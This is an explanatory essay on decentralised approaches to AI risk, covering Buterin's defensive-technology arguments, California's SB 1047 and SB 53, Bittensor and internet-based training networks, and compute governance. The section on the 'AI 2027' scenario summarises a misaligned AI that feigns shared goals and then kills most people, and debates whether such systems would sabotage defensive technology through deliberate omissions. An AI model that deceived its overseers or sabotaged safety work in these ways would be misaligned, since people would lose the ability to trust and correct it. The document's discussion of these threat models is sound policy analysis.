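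Defensive technology is a good answer to some of the catastrophic inventions that Bostrom calls black balls. Whether a home-made virus devastates a city depends partly on the air in its buildings, so filters might make the attack less destructive. They would not help against the cheap nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined. Settlements on other planets, which Buterin also supports, might keep civilisation going after such an attack, but most of the people attacked would still die. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly objected that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time. He wants to decide case by case whether to defend against a threat or stop it at its source. Buterin in effect does too, since his soft pause is a way of stopping a threat.

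### The dispute over "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In its worse ending, companies build a superintelligent AI that only appears to share human goals. In 2030 the AI releases a dozen engineered diseases, which kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the rest. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argued that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they were, even though people in it have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

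Buterin roughly calculated how much defensive measures could slow the spread of disease. An outbreak grows only while each patient infects more than one other person on average. He guessed that this number could fall by a factor of four with cleaner air, three with quick tests so that infected people know to stay at home, and 1.5 with modest improvements to people's immune systems. Together, these would reduce it 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even a measles outbreak would stop growing. The estimate assumes that nearly everyone is protected and that the measures work independently of one another, and an intelligent attacker would look for a disease that evaded them.

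Buterin expects software to favour defenders in the end because developers can search their own code before release, while attackers have to wait until afterwards. Once both have excellent AI tools for finding bugs, few flaws should be left to exploit. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some existing encryption before attackers did, but replacing the affected systems will take years, so this case only partly fits his argument. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI assistants on their own devices that warn them about manipulation. Politicians and officials would need these assistants first, which makes the task smaller.

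Kokotajlo's main objection is that nobody in the scenario has a trustworthy AI to build these defences. The leading companies all have misaligned systems, and the smaller ones have merged with them or gone out of business. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, added that these misaligned systems would be developing the defensive technologies, and could leave out important ones or build them badly. Tom Davidson, who researches AI's effects on power, thought this would be risky for the AI, because human experts could draw up their own list of the fifty most promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the experts would ever agree on whether an omission was an honest mistake.

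Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection, about human behaviour. He had not yet read Buterin's reply and was answering the general hope that defensive AI would stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why it had not been ready beforehand. His example shows that a defence can be technically possible and still arrive late because nobody was responsible for it or paid to build it.

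Buterin replied to some of this in advance. He argued that a partial defence might still deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and much to lose. He also acknowledged that he expected strong AI later than 2027 and that his arguments are weaker if it arrives sooner. In July 2025, when the length of the tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months, he estimated that it would reach a whole human career in the mid-2030s. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest tasks at up to 27 hours. At that pace, the longest tasks would reach 80,000 hours, a typical working life, in about three and a half years. The trend could break, but the evidence on timing, where Buterin said his case was most vulnerable, has moved towards his critics.

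Despite their argument, Buterin and Kokotajlo agreed on a good deal. Kokotajlo accepted that hostility to open-source AI could itself be dangerous, and that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan. He wants countries to govern AI development together. Buterin supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware and thinks slowing down superintelligence would be good. They differ mostly on what to do if coordination fails. In that case, Buterin wants capable AI to be widely distributed so that nobody gets far ahead, while Kokotajlo thinks it matters most that the strongest AI at any given time is trustworthy.

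### Paying for defence

Companies have little reason to build protection that benefits everyone. Nielsen points out that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks Buterin's first essay failed to explain how safety could become more profitable. Buterin's later answer, besides liability, is to find better ways to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid.

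One method he helped develop is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to people's donations. If the sponsor's fund is large enough, each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual donations, so many small donations bring in more than one large donation of the same total. A project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Buterin admits that this can become a popularity contest, in which an app with many fans receives more money than the obscure software it depends on. Something like an air-quality standard could have the same problem.

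He has also spent a lot of his own money. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of coins as a marketing stunt. He gave some to an Indian Covid-19 relief fund and financed Balvi, which supports open-source work on clean air, tests and vaccines. In spring 2021 he gave 1,050 ether, then worth about $4 million, to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

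Another part of the windfall went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the safety-focused organisation that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. MEXC puts that donation at $500 million. Buterin said in 2026 that FLI was working on a broad plan against existential risks when he donated, but had since turned to cultural and political campaigning. He supports some of its recent moves but has distanced himself from the campaign as a whole.

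Buterin particularly worries that politically enforced biosafety restrictions could lead to a ban on open-source AI. The danger is plausible, because people can retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, and a government that relied on those safeguards might decide that nobody should have the weights. Buterin would rather fund secure hardware and early pandemic detection. His soft pause would also need political enforcement, but people could still run models on their laptops.

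## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Decentralists had been arguing about what safety rules might do to open models and small companies, and now they had a specific bill to debate. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By July the lobbying was so bitter that Wiener compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, as Fortune (2024) reported.

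### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both chambers in late August, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. People who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible as developers only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

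The largest open-weight model of mid-2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than two-fifths of SB 1047's computation threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model. The model was closer to the bill's cost threshold. Meta reported about 31 million hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $60 million to $120 million at an assumed $2 to $4 an hour.

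Its successors might not have stayed exempt for long. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest open model would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exclusion close to the "marginal risk" test that a16z's partners favour. From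 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

The bill also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to keep records on any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The records had to show who the customer was, how they paid (including any cryptocurrency wallet) and which internet addresses they used. Cypherpunks would have disliked this part of the bill most, though little of the public argument was about it.

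Only the state's attorney general could sue to enforce the safety duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

### Who took which side

The case for SB 1047 was partly an argument against concentrated power. The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power. The last group's director, Teri Olle, wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

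Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill, and Elon Musk did so in August. Professors who supported it argued in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that voluntary promises put careful companies at a disadvantage. By June the supporters registered with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) included a large trade union and several safety-research groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had backed Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s, registered as willing to support the bill if it was amended.

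The bill's opponents included the state's chamber of commerce, a16z, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it. The free-market groups R Street Institute and TechFreedom later signed a letter asking for a veto, according to *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published by the industry group Chamber of Progress.

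### Did developers risk jail?

In a letter signed by about 140 start-ups, Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It argued that the law should hold "those who abuse these tools" responsible rather than the companies that build them, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

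The warning about jail referred to a clause that required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the warning false because perjury means knowingly lying under oath: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He was right about the law, and Andreessen Horowitz mostly conceded the point. But the firm argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements, and that their lawyers would make them list so many dangers that the certificates would be useless.

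Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August. The amended bill created no new criminal offence, as Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, though existing law on filing false documents with the state still applied.

Wiener's letter was not entirely accurate either. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the committee's analysis, the attorney general could also act on an imminent threat.

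### Would the bill have banned open models?

Y Combinator also feared a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", mainly because the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out in May that developers lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. The group thought the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

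Wiener replied that the shutdown duty had never applied to copies outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". The June wording was still unclear because, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed, it applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to modified versions and other copies, not to the covered model itself. The final text applied the limit to both, so a company could have published its weights without keeping a way to switch off other people's copies.

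Fine-tuning was the more serious difficulty for open models. The original developer would have had to consider what a model might do after other people had modified it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this was possible. According to a leak, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while the company's own guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one for every 65 million in the original training, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible until someone else had used nearly a third as much computation as the minimum for a covered model.

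In August Wiener replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The new duty was easier to meet, but it might still have allowed one company to sell access to a model while prohibiting another from publishing the weights of the same model. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company selling access could rely on filters and close suspicious accounts, while the company publishing the weights would know that users could remove its safeguards. Supporters of the bill could call this difference its purpose, while a decentralist would see a legal advantage for companies that keep control of their models.

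SB 1047 would not have banned open models in general, or any that existed in 2024, but it could have prevented the release of a dangerous one later. The AI Alliance asked for specific exceptions for open-source developers but did not get them. Its members still wanted the bill vetoed because they expected it to increase reliance on proprietary systems.

### Would it have protected large firms?

Andreessen Horowitz argued that big companies have "armies of lawyers" to deal with rules like SB 1047's, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The firm also said that even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It cited the fact that many had raised that much from investors, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model.

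The firm also listed three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, including Llama 3.1 405B, as a sign that the bill would soon reach start-ups. However, this lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three was made that way. The firm compared the thresholds to 1990s export limits on "supercomputers", which would now apply to smartphones. But faster chips also make each operation cheaper, so a start-up could pass 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million, in which case the bill would not cover its model.

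The complaint about fine-tuning was stronger because the bill then set no minimum cost for it, and from 2027 officials could have lowered the threshold far enough to cover small companies. Wiener's August amendments added a $10 million minimum that the agency could not change.

In 2023 Marc Andreessen had borrowed the term "bootleggers" for those who stand to profit from regulation. By his argument, large AI companies should have wanted SB 1047, but Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether people who had predicted a permanent monopoly for OpenAI would now take that back. OpenAI's opposition is good evidence that it did not expect to profit from the bill. It is weaker evidence about whether the bill would have favoured large companies, since a rule can burden them and burden slightly smaller ones more. The difference would probably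 have been modest under SB 1047, as a $5 million audit would add at most 5 per cent to the training costs of the smallest covered developer and 0.5 per cent to those of one that spent $1 billion.

### Speech and the level of government

Free speech mattered less in this fight than it had in the cypherpunks' campaign against export controls. Andreessen Horowitz argued across fourteen pages that the bill was vague and unconstitutionally interfered with trade between states, but cited free-speech cases only in a footnote about how unclear laws deter people. The bill restricted what developers could publish but, unlike the rules Bernstein had challenged, did not require them to get a licence first. Critics might have had a better chance of using free speech to challenge the requirement to publish safety plans. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not force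 social-media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

Many opponents said that the federal government should write any such law. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for "a national approach" to avoid conflicting state rules. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that the committee had jurisdiction over AI. OpenAI also preferred federal action. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Longterm Wiki.

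This objection is awkward for a decentralist, who would normally rather have fifty states experiment than one government decide for all of them. But fifty different sets of rules would favour companies with large legal departments. Wiener compared the bill to California's privacy law, which applies to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters are. The bill's definition of a developer does not mention California, so Andreessen Horowitz had some reason to complain that the text was not limited to companies doing business there.

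### What the amendments changed politically

Other amendments addressed fears of an overbearing regulator. Wiener dropped plans for a new Frontier Model Division and gave its main duties to an existing agency, under a nine-member board with a seat for the open-source community. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. This partly met Anthropic's main request. The company had objected to broad enforcement before any harm occurred. In June the committee had removed a provision that asked developers to judge, before training a model, whether it was dangerous.

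Amodei then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, as quoted in Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Few opponents changed their position as much. The House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems". The blog From the New World described the change as going from nuking Silicon Valley three times to "only nuking it twice". The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

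### Buterin's dissent

Buterin shares many of the opponents' fears about central control, but in January 2025 he wrote that he had disagreed with those who called SB 1047 a threat to open source. The bill's cost thresholds affected only the most powerful models, and he thought even Llama 3 was probably below them. He did object that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation".

He gave two examples. DeepSeek had trained V3, one of the best models available in December 2024, for only about $6 million. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by using more computing power each time someone asked a question, but the bill counted only the computing power used in training.

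Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the threshold for the number of operations, but a model as cheap as V3 would have stayed exempt unless the legislature lowered the $100 million minimum. A supporter could answer that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the most expensive models. Even then, the thresholds would cover the first dangerous model but miss cheaper ones that later matched its abilities. This is one reason Buterin prefers liability, which does not depend on how a developer built the model.

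### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

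Newsom vetoed the bill, as the decentralists wanted, but mostly for different reasons. He did not mention open source, free speech or regulatory capture. He rejected the claim that California had no role, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", and said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His doubts about size thresholds resemble Buterin's. But he thought the bill might cover too few models, while a16z feared it would cover too many developers. A law based on his reasoning could have covered the small open models that SB 1047 did not.

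Governor Newsom's veto message may not give all his motives, because both sides had lobbied him hard. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations".

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on that idea. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

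| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
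| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of training compute costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. It answers much of the open-source objection, because developers can publish weights without having to guarantee what strangers will do with them. The revenue threshold protects start-ups more directly than a limit on training costs. Buterin's criticism still applies, because a cheaply trained model can stay below 10^26 operations. Under the law, a state department only recommends updates each year.

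Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with state rules. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, welcomed the law's allowances for start-ups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought could entrench the largest companies. Opponents of state rules increasingly turned to the federal government to override them.

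In 2026 Senator Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders would verify, according to Wiener's office. The legislators wanted the companies to start at once instead of racing until governments caught up. Such an agreement would need no new regulator, but it would require the most powerful AI companies to co-ordinate.

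## Crypto networks that train AI models

Andrej Karpathy criticised OpenAI's openness in 2018, pointing out that free research mostly helps whoever owns the most computers. Several start-ups hope to get around this by combining computers that belong to strangers. They want to create models that rival those of the leading companies but belong to everyone who helped train them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan estimated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the best-known of these start-ups had raised about $145 million.

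### Why training needs fast links

To train a language model, developers feed it text in batches. After each batch, the chips calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts that text slightly better. The simplest way to use many machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different batch. The machines then average their adjustments, which keeps the copies identical, and start the next step. In an ordinary data centre, the chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. An internet connection carries 100 to 1,000 times less data per second than the links inside a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms*, a post by the start-up Pluralis.

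If a model has 10 billion parameters and the adjustment to each takes two bytes, a full set of adjustments is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes ten seconds of computing, a machine that shares its adjustments after every step spends 160 of every 170 seconds waiting, or about 94 per cent of its time. If it shares after every 100 steps, it computes for 1,000 seconds and waits for 160, so it spends about 14 per cent of its time waiting. In general, a machine that takes *n* steps of *t* seconds each between exchanges of *s* seconds spends a fraction *s*/(*s* + *nt*) of its time waiting.

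When machines share less often, their copies of the model drift apart. Each machine adjusts its copy to its own text, and the average of these copies can be worse than one copy that learned from all the text. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. They lost only a little accuracy with 500 steps between exchanges, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research institute Epoch AI. But the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

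The company Covenant AI therefore had its participants share every 30 steps and send much smaller messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. From each block of 4,096 adjustments, a participant sends only the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its place in the block, so the block needs 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every adjustment as a 32-bit number. The participant keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next message. For a model with 72 billion parameters, this shrinks each message from 288 gigabytes to about two. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then shared for 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh as large, in 2024, the chips were busy 82 per cent of the time, even though participants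 shared only every 100 steps.

Pluralis divides the model itself among the machines, so people can take part with graphics cards too small to hold all of it. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, most using consumer cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Pluralis ran a few of the machines itself. No participant ever had the complete weights.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from its best answers. Distance between machines matters less here because each machine can generate answers by itself. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, producing INTELLECT-2. The new model seems to have done worse on tests than the original, though Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be unrelated to distance. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3,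 centrally.

### How Bittensor pays strangers

Volunteers might donate some computing time, but few would lend a rack of expensive chips for months. Bittensor, the largest crypto network for AI by market value, pays people in its own currency, TAO. All the TAO in circulation was worth about $3.4 billion in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). The network then had 128 "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work with up to 256 participants. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Bittensor regularly creates new tokens and divides them among the subnets. Within each subnet, miners receive 41 per cent, validators 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner 18 per cent.

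Validators could easily cheat by giving high scores to their friends. To prevent this, Bittensor gives more weight to validators with a larger "stake", meaning TAO that they or their backers have locked up in the network. Lui and Sun (2025) explain in *Bittensor Protocol* that the software finds the median score, weighted by stake, and cuts back scores far above it. For example, if validators with 60 per cent of the stake give a miner 0.2 and the rest give it 0.9, the weighted median is 0.2, and the high scores bring the miner little or nothing extra. Validators who stray from the median also earn less. The system can withstand a dishonest minority, but anyone who controls more than half the stake can decide what counts as good work.

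In Miller and Drexler's "agoric" scheme, programs would have earned money from whoever wanted their services. Bittensor's miners instead earn newly issued tokens, which dilute existing holdings, and validators decide which miners receive them. A subnet can therefore pay people for work that no customer wants. The value of this pay also depends on the token's price, which in April 2026 was more than 65 per cent below its peak of two years earlier.

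Covenant AI used a Bittensor subnet to train Covenant-72B. A validator tested each participant's adjustments by applying them to the model and measuring whether it predicted a sample of text better. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, the validator also checked whether the adjustments improved predictions more on the text assigned to that participant or on other text, and gave a negative score if they helped more with the other text. The system also scaled each contribution so that a single huge one could not dominate the average.

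After Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, the same subnet began a contest called Teutonic, in which anyone could take the current best model, train it further by any method and submit the result. A submission replaced that model as "king" if it predicted text better by a statistically convincing margin. The subnet held 2,163 of these duels in 70 days, and challengers won 203, according to the model's web page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Slow connections are not a problem in the contest because miners train alone. But it cannot combine their computing power in one large run, and the work of more than 90 per cent of challengers did not improve the final model.

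### What the networks have produced

The table compares the main models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The compute figures again assume six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could take part | MMLU, per cent |
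|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.3 × 10^23 | Anyone | Not available |
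| Teutonic-I (Bittensor) | 8.6 billion | Not known | Not known | Anyone | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta only | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest finished run of its kind in late 2026, roughly matched Llama 2 with a little over half the computation. It did somewhat better on MMLU and somewhat worse on two common-sense tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models were trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Still, the result is good evidence that the method works at this size.

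The score for Teutonic-I is harder to interpret. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and may have beaten one eight times as large because the miners had better training text. Another possibility is that they trained it on the test questions. This can't be ruled out, because the model's web page does not identify the training data or report any check for this. Nobody had independently reproduced the scores when the page appeared.

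All of these models are far behind the frontier. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with four options each, Teutonic-I scored 34 per cent and Covenant-72B scored 30. By late 2025 the best commercial models were scoring above 90 per cent on the hardest part of that test. Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while companies use tens or hundreds of thousands to train frontier models. He thinks people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, and he can imagine networks like this supplying many of the models that run on people's own devices. They would compete there with companies' open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according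 to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the networks' largest training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible but doubts that the networks will gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model about the size of GPT-4 in 100 days. People have bought about $30 billion worth of equipment to earn Bitcoin's rewards, and the same money would pay for an AI data centre able to train a frontier model. If these comparisons are a guide, the networks could reach the frontier only by paying people very well.

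Growth seems to have slowed since Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026. At 20-fold a year, the record should have risen about sevenfold in the next eight months, but no larger finished run seems to have followed. In *Teutonic is live*, the enthusiasts' site TAO Daily had anticipated a model with 30 billion parameters within a month and one with a trillion in the long term. The next model in the series, Teutonic-II, has about 110 billion parameters, but they are still random numbers in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's starting point. The model would use only about 7 billion of them for each token, so training it on a trillion tokens would take less than a tenth of the computation that went into Covenant-72B.

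### Who holds the tokens and the keys

Lui and Sun analysed nearly two years of Bittensor's records, covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half the subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets together held most of the stake, which would have been enough to control the scores. Rewards were less concentrated, with 24 per cent going to the richest 1 per cent of wallets in the median subnet. But a miner's stake predicted its earnings much better than its performance score did.

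These figures may overstate or understate the concentration of power, because one person can own many wallets, and one wallet can hold the stake of many small backers who are free to move it elsewhere. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor let token holders decide through a market how much each subnet receives. Previously, the 64 largest validators had decided this. A year later, holders had put only about 20 per cent of the TAO in circulation into subnets, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author discloses a business interest in the network. So a minority of the tokens still determined which projects got paid.

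Voting by wealth is normal in companies, where large shareholders can outvote small ones. However, company directors have legal duties to their shareholders, and it is unclear who owes any such duty to a Bittensor miner.

Three people hold the keys for upgrading Bittensor's software. On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that his company was leaving the network, saying that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, effectively controlled all three keys and deployed changes whenever he liked. Dare called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement.

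Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not respond to the claim about the three keys. Steeves then became the first author of the technical report on Teutonic, which runs on Covenant AI's old subnet. This shows how important one founder remained, though it does not prove Dare's accusations.

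A defender of Bittensor could reply that Covenant AI was able to leave. Anyone can still download its model, and a team that left an ordinary company would probably have had to leave the model behind.

The Covenant-72B run itself also depended on a few parties. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes more than 70 contributors using commodity hardware, but each had to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. At most 20 could contribute to a round, and they exchanged their work through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI chose the training text and the model's design, and altered the training schedule when progress slowed. The run was far more decentralized architecturally than politically, in Buterin's terms, and it fits Qureshi's image of a leaking barrel.

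### Compute governance

Governments would find AI training harder to supervise if the computing power for it were spread across many small owners. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres that developers need to build and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for this approach. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell. Officials can count them and measure the work they do. Only a few companies can design and make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place, using a lot of electricity. A government could therefore hope to know about every large run and whom to contact about it.

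Such a government could require reports of large training runs, keep a register of chips, or require several parties to agree before a risky run begins. Buterin's soft pause is also a form of compute governance. The same tools could disperse power if governments used them to give universities and start-ups more computing power, as California plans to do with CalCompute.

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, raise some of the decentralists' objections themselves. They warn that badly designed controls could invade people's privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, monitoring in ways that protect privacy, and imposing controls only where acting after the harm would be too late. They also want procedural safeguards and a regular review of which technologies still need control. These limits would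 reassure a decentralist only if officials kept to them, and critics of the Clipper chip would have doubted that officials would do so.

Training over long distances weakens the assumption that large runs are few and visible, but how much depends on who does the training. Large companies already spread runs over several data centres because no single site has enough electricity, but one company still coordinates the work, so a government knows whom to ask. A network of strangers might have no such coordinator. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for networks without one, and noted in 2025 that no training network had fully achieved this. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how large a model regulators can control if enforcement relies on training happening in big data centres.

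The models in the table are still so small that a government following the advice to ignore small-scale computing would probably leave them alone. The training runs are also quite visible, since Lidin and colleagues could count their own participants from Bittensor's public records. A regulator might be able to see such a run but have nobody to order to stop it.

Chips also remain scarce. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful, because the new methods change how people can combine chips without reducing how many they need. They also expect the largest companies to adopt any method that proves better than their own.

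### Who could correct or stop a harmful model?

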